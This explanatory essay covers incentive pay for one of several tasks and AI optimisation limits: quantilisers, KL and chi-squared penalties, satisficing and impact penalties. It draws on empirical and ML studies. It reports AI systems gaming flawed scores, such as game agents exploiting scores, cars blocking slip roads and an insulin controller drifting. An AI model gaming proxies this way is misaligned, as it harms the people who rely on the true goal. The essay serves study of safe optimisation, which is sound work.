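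For this reason Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky. It is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it, or getting it meant giving up a great deal. This largely agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who expected an agent to seize resources instead of trading for them only when it was far stronger than everyone else.

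More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but they are so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. In the Bit Universe, however, burning a cell makes it useless to whoever lives there, so the agent's gain is someone else's loss by assumption.

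## Paying people for one of two tasks

When a school pays teachers for exam results, its objective leaves out most of teaching. Unlike the agent in the Bit Universe, teachers usually put some effort into parts of the job that don't affect their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model what happens to that effort when pay for another task rises. One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

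### How effort on one task responds to pay for the other

Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which the exams measure, and t₂ the effort on curiosity, which they don't. Each unit of t₁ earns the teacher a₁ in pay. Each unit of t₂ brings a₂, which may just be the satisfaction of seeing pupils take an interest. Together the efforts cost the teacher C(t₁, t₂) in fatigue and lost free time, so the teacher maximises

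a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁, t₂).

(Luck also affects exam results. But if pay rises in a straight line with results, the risk is the same at every level of effort, so it doesn't alter the choice.)

Write C₁ and C₂ for the marginal costs of the two tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each marginal cost rises with effort on its own task, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. At the best choice, the last unit of effort on each task costs exactly what it brings in, so a₁ = C₁ and a₂ = C₂. If a₁ rises slightly and a₂ stays the same, C₁ has to rise by the same amount and C₂ has to stay put:

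C₁₁ · dt₁/da₁ + C₁₂ · dt₂/da₁ = 1

C₁₂ · dt₁/da₁ + C₂₂ · dt₂/da₁ = 0.

Solving these two equations gives

dt₂/da₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is positive if the cost function curves upwards in every direction, so the sign of the response depends only on C₁₂. Paying for basic skills reduces t₂ if effort on basic skills makes work on curiosity more costly, and raises t₂ if it makes that work less costly. The response is zero at every level of pay exactly when C₁₂ is zero everywhere, meaning that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each task. Effort on curiosity then stays exactly the same, not just the same on average, however large the bonus. A fixed number of working hours could still link the tasks, because time would have a shadow price.

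Take the cost (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + c·t₁t₂, for which C₁₂ = c. Suppose a₂ stays at 1 while the school raises a₁ from 1 to 2. With c = 0.5, the new efforts have to satisfy t₁ + 0.5t₂ = 2 and 0.5t₁ + t₂ = 1, so t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 0. The same calculation for other values of c gives:

| c | Effort on the rewarded task | Effort on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separable) | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 2 | 0.67 → 0 |
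| −0.5 (complements) | 2 → 3.33 | 2 → 2.67 |

### Effort that nobody pays for

Economic models with a single task usually assume that people don't work without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this assumption is harmless with one task, but that unpaid effort can matter a great deal with several. In the example, the unpaid effort comes from a₂. If a₂ were 0 instead of 1, a teacher with c = 0 or c = 0.5 would put no effort into curiosity at either rate of pay, so the bonus couldn't reduce it. With c = −0.5, effort on curiosity would still rise, from 0.67 to 1.33.

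The formula also assumes that the bonus doesn't affect a₂. If paying teachers for exam results made them care less about the rest of the job, and a₂ fell to 0.8, t₂ would fall to 0.8 even with a separable cost.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who enjoys working up to some limit and doesn't mind how the time is divided between tasks. Suppose a teacher is happy to work 30 hours a week. If the salary is fixed, the school can ask for 15 hours on each task. Any bonus for basic skills, however small, then moves all the teacher's time to them. (C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ are equal here, so the denominator is zero and the formula doesn't apply.) Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is indispensable, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus, at least among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to the measured result. This result assumes that the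 teacher follows the school's wishes when indifferent, much as the depth of the lake depended on how the manager's search settled ties.

When the tasks compete less completely, the school may only need to reduce the bonus. Suppose each unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to the school, and exam results measure t₁ perfectly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best rate of pay for the school and the teacher combined is 2 − 2c. This is 2 if the cost is separable, 1 if c = 0.5 and 3 if c = −0.5. The school could also give the two tasks to different teachers. Each teacher's cost then depends on only one kind of effort, so the combined cost is separable even if it wouldn't be for one teacher doing both.

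### Faster work in Chinese factories

Nobody can observe C₁₂ directly, but an experiment can measure how a bonus for one task affects the other. In a factory, quantity and quality are likely to compete, because a worker who takes more care over each item usually makes fewer. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied a bonus for quantity in Chinese factories. The managers could see only how much each worker produced, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. The data include more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers.

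According to the 2013 version of the paper, workers on a flat base wage produced much more under the bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers whose base pay was already a piece rate produced only slightly more, with no effect on quality. The published version makes the more cautious claim that workers traded quality for quantity, but that the effect was statistically significant only for those on a flat wage.

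Speed and quality may still have competed for the piece-rate workers. Their output hardly rose, so there was little extra speed to reduce quality. They had also been earning by the piece before the experiment, and may already have cut quality as far as they could get away with. Similarly, in the example with c = 0.5, raising a₁ from 2 to 3 leaves effort on the other task at 0 because it can't fall any further.

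### British doctors and the choice of baseline

In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying general practitioners for meeting quality targets, under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues compared the quality of care after the scheme began with projections based on earlier trends, for activities inside and outside the scheme.

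Medical Xpress' *Study raises concern over 'unintended consequences' of GP reward scheme* (2011), a notice from the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the quality of rewarded activities improved significantly in the first year and then levelled off. The scheme had no overall effect on unrewarded activities in the first year, but by the third year their quality was significantly below the projection, possibly because practices were concentrating on patients who brought in rewards.

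Yet Doran and colleagues also report substantial improvements on all indicators between 2001 and 2007. Unrewarded care therefore improved, but by less than it would have without the scheme, according to the estimate. They describe the harm as small.

The second comparison is the relevant one for judging the payments, but it depends on the projection. The scheme covered the whole country, so there were no practices outside it to use as a control group. In a reply to critics, Doran and colleagues agree that a trial would have been better, but defend their method as the best available without a control group. They also note that their model was log-linear, so they weren't simply extending a straight line. Still, improvement often slows once the easiest gains have been made. If it was about to slow anyway, the shortfall would be partly due to a projection that was too high. A larger sample of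 patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve this doubt.

Evidence from after the payments ended could help, because any care displaced by rewarded work should then recover. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, systematically reviewed studies of the introduction and withdrawal of the payments, looking at quality one and three years later. Their quantitative analysis included only studies with at least three measurements before the change and three after it. This makes it easier to separate a change from an existing trend, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a control group.

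### Exam prizes in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a randomised trial in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools chosen at random from a group of 100, and the other 50 schools were the control group. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. They depended on the whole school's results in government exams over two years, and pupils who missed an exam counted as having a very low score. The charity also set its own exam, which had no effect on the prizes. In the second year, this exam covered English and maths and consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas the government exams were mostly multiple choice.

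The ranges in this table follow from the published standard errors. Test scores are in standard deviations, and the other effects are in percentage points.

| Outcome in the second year | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Government exams | +0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| The charity's exam | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.11 |
| Test-preparation sessions held | +7.4 | 0.7 to 14.1 |
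| Teacher attendance | +0.2 | −5.1 to 5.5 |
| Pupils given homework | −0.8 | −9.6 to 8.0 |

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. The rest came from higher scores, and pupils seem to have improved at multiple-choice questions in particular. Glewwe and colleagues found little evidence of broader learning.

The estimates for the unrewarded outcomes are close to zero, but some are stronger evidence of "no change" than others, depending on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the prizes had raised scores on the charity's exam by 0.14, as much as on the government exams, the study would have had only about a 57% chance of finding a significant effect, given this standard error. For a rise half as large, the chance would have been about 18%. Glewwe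 and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates for the two exams don't differ significantly from each other. The table adjusts both exams for earlier scores. Without that adjustment, the estimate for the charity's exam is 0.02, with an even wider range, from −0.17 to 0.22.

The result for attendance is more informative. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about 20% of the time, and the data are hard to reconcile with a change of more than 5 or 6 percentage points in either direction. The prizes didn't solve the problem of absent teachers, but they could have reduced absence by a quarter without the study detecting it.

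Glewwe and colleagues found no fall in the unrewarded outcomes, which they say would have fallen if narrow and broad teaching had been substitutes. One likely reason is that teachers could do the extra work without cutting other teaching. Kenyan teachers hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. Since many were also missing lessons, they had time to spare. If so, the finding may not carry over to schools where teachers already work long hours.

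An unrewarded outcome can also stay the same because the bonus doesn't work. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, mention experiments in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning. If a bonus doesn't change how much effort teachers put into the rewarded subjects, the experiment can't show whether other subjects compete with them for that effort.

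### Better science results in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan and Sundararaman's experiment covered 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses for each teacher's own results, 100 to bonuses for the results of the whole school, and 100 to a control group. The bonuses depended on how much pupils improved in maths and in Telugu, the local language, and averaged about 3% of a year's salary. The same teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so teachers could easily have taken time from science to teach more maths.

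After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in Telugu. They also scored higher in two subjects that earned no bonus, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. The 95% ranges for these two subjects, 0.03 to 0.20 and 0.08 to 0.28, both exclude zero, so the study had enough power to detect a modest rise. By the second year, the schools knew that pupils would sit the science and social studies tests and that the results wouldn't count towards bonuses.

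The teachers may not have put any more effort into science, even though this result looks like the case of complements in the model. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman controlled for each pupil's gains in maths and Telugu, the advantage in the other subjects almost disappeared. The remaining effect in science was slightly negative, at −0.05, but not significant at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that the schools did nothing different in science and social studies, and that pupils learned more in those subjects because they had become better at maths and especially at reading. The analysis is only suggestive, because pupils' gains in maths and Telugu were not assigned at random.

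If this explanation is right, the science scores rose even though effort on science stayed about the same. A separable cost guarantees only that the worker's effort on the other task doesn't change. The result of that task can still change if it depends on the rewarded task, just as the lake depended on the mill's output.

Teachers were absent 25% of the time in schools with bonuses and 23% in control schools, a difference that chance could explain. Observers found both groups actively teaching at similar rates, 42% and 43% of the time. But in interviews, 16% of the teachers in bonus schools mentioned giving extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5% of the others, and 30% mentioned giving practice tests, compared with 14%. As in Kenya, the extra work apparently didn't take time from ordinary lessons. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite the economist Derek Neal's argument that incentive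 pay is most likely to do good where teachers make little effort without it. The benefit of raising their total effort can then outweigh the harm of distorting how they divide it.

### Why the gains spread in one country and not the other

The two experiments on teachers' pay had similar designs, and in both the bonuses barely changed attendance. Glewwe and colleagues, who knew of early results from India, thought it hard to tell whether the outcomes differed because of the countries, the programmes or the ways of measuring learning.

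One possible explanation is what the teachers did to earn their rewards. In Kenya, much of the gain came from getting pupils to sit the exams and teaching them not to leave blanks, which wouldn't help much on a test in a different format. In Andhra Pradesh, pupils did better on both unfamiliar and standard questions, and on both written and multiple-choice answers. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that preparing for exams may not differ much from good teaching in India, where exams are central to the school system. Reading skills also help with nearly every other subject.

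The rewards also differed. All the Kenyan prizes depended on the whole school's average result, so each teacher gained little from working harder alone. In Andhra Pradesh, individual bonuses raised maths and Telugu scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, and school-wide bonuses raised them by 0.15. The Kenyan trial may therefore have had both a weaker incentive and a less precise measurement, which would make any spillover to other learning harder to find.

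We can't tell from these studies how often paying for one task harms another, because employers don't choose at random which tasks to reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully. If employers tend to avoid bonuses where they expect the most damage, the schemes in use will look safer than bonuses generally are. The Chinese experiment partly avoids this problem, because the researchers introduced a bonus for quantity where managers weren't checking quality.

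## Choosing at random among good options: limited optimisation

A school can limit the harm from a bonus by paying a smaller one. The designer of an automated system can weaken optimisation more directly, by making the system choose at random among fairly good options instead of always taking the best. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined a precise version of this idea, called a *quantiliser*.

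A quantiliser needs an objective and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimisation. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to perform them. The quantiliser ranks the actions by the objective and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best action the base distribution contains.

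Suppose an experienced mill manager might choose any of 100 plans with equal probability. The plan with the highest output drains the lake, which costs the town £500,000, and the other plans cost it nothing. Imitating the manager costs the town £5,000 on average. A maximiser always drains the lake, which costs £500,000. A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the top ten plans, so it costs the town £50,000 on average.

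### A limit on the expected cost

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Actions in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains.) So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. If the cost c(a) is never negative, then

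E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times its baseline value when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The proof works for any non-negative cost, including one nobody has thought of.

Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee of this kind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why. A method that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does would exceed the quantiliser's limit on expected cost if that action carried all the cost. Among methods that stay within this 1/q cap, the quantiliser scores highest on the objective because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

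### How far any other variable can move

A cost can only do harm, but the depth of the lake can move in either direction. Let Y be any variable outside the objective, and let the weight w(a) = Q(a)/D(a) be the factor by which the quantiliser changes an action's probability. The weight averages 1 under the base distribution and plays the part of relative fitness in the Price equation, so

E_Q[Y] − E_D[Y] = Cov(w, Y).

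A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For a quantiliser, w equals 1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the average of w² is 1/q and the variance of w is 1/q − 1. Therefore

|E_Q[Y] − E_D[Y]| ≤ SD(Y) × √(1/q − 1).

With q = 0.1, no variable's average can move by more than 3 standard deviations. A variable reaches this limit if it has one value for the top tenth of actions and another for the rest. Most variables move less. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of a variable identical to the score moves by 1.75 standard deviations. If a variable and the score follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.3, the variable's average moves by 0.53 standard deviations.

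KL divergence gives another limit. It is the average of ln(Q(a)/D(a)) over the actions that the optimiser picks, which for a quantiliser is ln(1/q). To move a variable's average by a given amount at the smallest possible KL divergence, an optimiser has to multiply the probability of each value y by a factor proportional to e^(λy), for some constant λ. For a bell curve, this slides the whole curve sideways without changing its shape, and sliding it by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. So the average of a bell-curve variable can move by at most

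σ × √(2 × KL).

The limits for three quantilisers, in standard deviations of the variable, are:

| q | Any variable (variance of the weights) | Any bell-curve variable (KL divergence) | Actual shift of a bell-curve variable identical to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 3.03 | 2.67 |

Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version but give no explicit formula. For any light-tailed variable, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the variable's average can shift, and the shift tends to zero as the KL divergence does.

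These limits reach zero only when q = 1 and the quantiliser only imitates. At any smaller q, only mean independence guarantees that the average of Y stays at its baseline. This guarantee holds at every q because the weights depend only on the score (provided that the rule for breaking ties ignores Y).

The limit based on variance requires some idea of the variable's standard deviation, because an omitted effect that averages zero under the base distribution can still have a large average among the selected plans. Suppose that among 100 plans, one has an unmeasured benefit of 100, another has an unmeasured harm of 100, and only the harmful plan is in the top tenth. Choosing at random from the top tenth then lowers the average effect from 0 to −10. If the benefit and harm were a million each, the average would fall to −100,000. Carey proves that when omitted effects can be arbitrarily large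 in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. His forum post *When to use quantilization* suggests that this is the right assumption for a fully autonomous system, whose actions may have complicated consequences far into the future. If the possible harm has a known maximum but the benefit doesn't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers.

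### Best-of-n and KL penalties

A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. An option that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution is kept if it is drawn and outscores the other n − 1 draws, so its weight is n × uⁿ⁻¹. This weight never exceeds n, so the expected cost is at most n times its baseline value.

Best-of-10 has the same limit on harm as a 0.1-quantiliser, but it optimises less. It raises a normally distributed score by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantiliser. The variance of the best-of-n weights is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 4.26 for n = 10, so no variable's average can move by more than √4.26 ≈ 2.06 standard deviations.

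Another method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. The optimiser maximises

E[score] − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often train language models this way, with a reward learned from people's judgements as the score and the original model as the base distribution. The solution is a softmax choice, which multiplies each option's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

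The weights again depend only on the score, so mean independence would still keep the averages of other variables at their baselines. But the weights have no fixed cap, so the optimiser can choose a rare option almost every time if its score is high enough. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and scores 20 points more than every other action. With β = 1, the optimiser chooses it 99.8% of the time, because the 20 extra points exceed the KL divergence of about 14. A 0.1-quantiliser would choose it at most once in 100,000 decisions.

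An optimiser that picks the single action with the best combination of score and familiarity is riskier still. Carey points out that if the possible actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so choosing any one with certainty removes all limits on the harm.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficer seems less likely than a maximiser to do anything extreme, but the definition doesn't determine which adequate option it picks.

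Suppose the mill needs a certain output, and ten of the manager's 100 plans achieve it, including the one that drains the lake. A system that always picks the draining plan is a satisficer, and so is one that picks the first adequate plan in alphabetical order. The expected cost to the town could be anything from zero to £500,000, so satisficing alone doesn't limit that cost any better than full maximisation does.

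The designer can limit the expected cost by specifying how the system picks a plan. If the system draws plans from the base distribution until it finds an adequate one, it is a quantiliser, with q equal to the share of adequate plans. Here q is 0.1 and the expected cost is £50,000. A more demanding target makes q smaller. If only one plan in a million is adequate, the expected cost could be up to a million times its baseline value.

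According to MIRI, a satisficer could also cause extreme outcomes by building a maximiser, since a maximiser will usually meet the target. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if handing control to a maximiser is very rare in the base distribution.

### When a KL penalty fails

With heavy-tailed errors, an optimiser can raise its average score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the base distribution arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues prove this by making extreme scores slightly more likely. They raise the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. For any fixed c, the KL divergence falls to zero as t rises.

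Consider errors with a probability x⁻³ of exceeding x, for x of at least 1, and let the optimiser raise the probability of an error above t to 10/t. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the average error rises by about 15 whatever the threshold:

| Threshold t | Probability of an error above t | KL divergence | Largest shift in a bell-curve variable (standard deviations) | Variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
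| 100 | 10⁻⁶ → 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ → 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ → 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 100 million |

In the last row, the optimiser behaves almost exactly as before but makes an enormous error once in 100,000 decisions. If the true value follows a bell curve, its average can hardly change. A tiny KL divergence also keeps omitted variables near their baselines if they follow bell curves, but it doesn't guarantee this for heavy-tailed variables. If the rare errors also caused damage in proportion to their size, the average damage would rise as much as the score.

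Kwa and colleagues stress that behaviour of this kind is only one way to get a high score under a KL penalty. They think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could allow the true value to rise. But if developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, the true value can't rise beyond some limit, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to end up near its baseline. In their toy model, an optimiser can raise its score without increasing the KL divergence by making its rare errors more extreme, but it must either make them less often or let the quality of its ordinary behaviour fall. Once the score is high, letting quality fall reduces it much less than making the errors less often.

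If the errors are light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true value, weakening the penalty raises the true value, without limit if that value has no maximum. This matches the result for plain selection above a threshold. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would also remove the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading system whose reward was limited in this way would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

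To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues studied one small model and one medium-sized one. Scores from the medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve for 16,000 passages written by a language model. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but would raise its average reward by less than 0.03. In the table, by contrast, a large gain required almost no KL divergence.

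The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee good results. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that optimising a small reward model too much reduced true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value.

### Penalising the variance of the weights

The last column of the table suggests a different penalty. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the variance of the weights, known as the chi-squared divergence, grows rapidly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum true reward.

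They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × variance of the weights)].

The proof amounts to splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The earlier limit on how far any variable can move then applies to the remainder.

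For a 0.1-quantiliser with a bell-curve proxy, the proxy gain is 1.75 and the variance of the weights is 9. A correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.50 standard deviations. This is well below the true gain of 1.58 that would result if the proxy and the true reward followed a joint bell curve. If the correlation is below about 0.81, the guarantee no longer rules out a loss.

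These calculations treat the whole course of behaviour as one choice. Limits on each decision are much weaker, because the effects can build up. Suppose the lake's depth changes at random from day to day, with a standard deviation of 5 cm and no overall trend. An optimiser that lowers the average daily change by 1 cm shifts that average by only 0.2 standard deviations. But after a year, the expected depth is 3.65 metres lower. Random changes alone would give the depth a standard deviation of 0.96 metres by then, so its average has moved by 3.8 standard deviations. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per day, but it adds up to 7.3 over the year, and √(2 × 7.3) is also 3.8.

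Weights multiply over successive decisions. If a 0.5-quantiliser makes ten decisions in a row, some combinations of actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the baseline. The expected total harm is still at most double its baseline value if it is a sum of separate harms from each decision and no decision affects later ones. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of actions, its expected value could rise 1,024-fold. To limit the increase to tenfold over all ten decisions, a designer would have to use a q of about 0.79 for each.

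Laidlaw and colleagues found that a program controlling insulin doses could keep each dose close to the base policy's and still produce very different glucose levels. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program tended to give slightly less each time. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations a policy leads to, as well as changes in its actions.

They tested several penalties on five tasks. The proxy for traffic, for instance, was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, so that vehicles already on the motorway could go faster while the others waited indefinitely. The medians of the true reward over five training runs were:

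| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

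(For the language model, penalising actions and penalising situations come to the same thing.)

Without a penalty, optimisation made the true reward far worse than under the base policy in every task. The chi-squared penalty prevented this and produced some improvement each time. In the pandemic task the improvement was small compared with training directly on the true reward, which gave −2.65. A KL penalty on the situations alone gave −10.24 there, which was better than the chi-squared penalty in the table. The 0.13 advantage for the language model could easily be chance, because the results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs.

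The table also shows each penalty at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which designers can't normally observe. For the language model, even the "true" reward was a larger reward model used in place of human judgement.

### Where the base distribution comes from

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, so they are only as good as the behaviour it describes. If 1% of a manager's plans would ruin the town, a 0.1-quantiliser could choose a ruinous plan 10% of the time. The baseline is also the result of imitating the manager, and that result may differ from the lake's starting state. If the manager usually lets the lake fall, a system that imitates the manager perfectly will too.

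*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trustworthy base distributions could come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the mill example, a 0.1-quantiliser leaves the lake alone nine times out of ten. Its owners might conclude from this that it is safe to lower q to 0.01, but the quantiliser would then be certain to drain the lake. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to make its successors quantilisers.

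The base distribution may also change once people know about the selection. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* suggested paying teachers for passing a threshold instead of for every extra mark. Good teachers who cared about their pupils could then pass without teaching to the test. Carey replied that a quantiliser would pick a teacher at random from those above the threshold, which works only if inflated results are limited to begin with. They may not be if every teacher exploits the test as far as possible.

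Carey tested approximate quantilisers in three computer games by training neural networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human attempts. He compared them with networks that imitated all the attempts and with programs trained to maximise a flawed score. The maximisers exploited the score in every game. In one game, the score measured how far forward a hopping figure leaned, so the figure leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

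The quantilisers achieved a better true score than the maximisers in all three games, but they rarely improved on plain imitation. In the hopping game, a network that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 attempts did much better than one that imitated them all, but networks that imitated larger top fractions did about as well as the one that imitated them all. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory provides a guarantee. Carey had only 380 pinball attempts, so the top tenth contained 38, and he notes that a network trained on a sample only approximates the quantiliser in the theorem.

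## Penalising an agent for changing its surroundings

A quantiliser stays close to familiar behaviour, but nothing in its objective protects the lake. Designers can add some protection with an *impact penalty*, a term subtracted from the objective in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings. It compares the state of the world with a baseline, unlike a KL penalty, which compares the agent's behaviour with some earlier behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think their results support impact penalties, and we can use their recommender to work out how large the penalty has to be.

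Suppose the recommender that maximises revenue plus quality now loses p points for every point by which diversity or well-being differs from 5. A small cut from 5 still gains 1 per point (10 units of freed budget at a shadow price of 0.1), but it now costs p. If p is at least 1, cutting never pays, and both attributes stay at exactly 5. In general, an omitted attribute stays put if

penalty per point ≥ shadow price × budget freed per point of reduction.

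With a smaller penalty, the recommender keeps cutting until the gain from a further cut no longer exceeds the penalty. At p = 0.5, it stops when both attributes have fallen to about 3.16. At that level, a cut frees only 6.3 units per point and the shadow price has dropped to 0.079, so the gain is down to 0.5 per point.

The threshold depends on both the objective and the attribute. If the designers doubled the weight on revenue and quality, the threshold would rise to 2, and a penalty of 1.5 would no longer keep diversity at 5.

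A squared penalty never keeps an attribute completely unchanged. If the penalty is k times the squared change, a cut of 0.01 gains about 0.01 and is penalised by only 0.0001k, so the gain from a small enough cut always exceeds the penalty. Diversity and well-being end at 4.58 if k = 1, at 4.95 if k = 10 and at 4.995 if k = 100.

Both kinds of penalty require someone to measure diversity and well-being, but the designers left well-being out of the objective because it was hard to measure. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of change that don't need a list of everything people care about.

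### Measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an agent that maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its utility from the task, R is its impact and μ is the strength of the penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that the agent can't make up for a huge impact with an even bigger gain. Their baseline is the world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

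One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. It is zero only if the AI leaves the distribution of these quantities unchanged. The actual values can still change, so the AI isn't penalised for unpredictable effects. If it serves a voter apricots for breakfast and this unpredictably swings a close election, that doesn't count as impact.

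Another of their measures is how much the expected value of any utility function in a large set depends on whether the AI is on. This only requires the utilities to be unchanged in expectation.

Taking the largest difference in probability can miss a large effect that is spread over many outcomes. Suppose a share index would end the year at one of 1,000 equally likely values without the AI, and at one of 1,000 entirely different values with it. The AI has changed every value the index could take, but no single value's probability has changed by more than 0.001. Adding up the differences would reveal the change.

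Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what the agent can still do. A simple version asks whether it can get back to the baseline state. But an agent that has to do something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, then pays the full penalty anyway, and has no reason to avoid further damage. *Relative reachability* instead considers every possible state x and averages the losses:

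d(s, s′) = average over x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. R(s, x) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can't reach x from s, R(s, x) is 0.

Suppose a room has ten vases that the agent can break but not mend, and nothing else in the room can change. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes half of the room's 1,024 states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only 0.001. The total penalty is higher for several broken vases than for one, but an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to spare the last.

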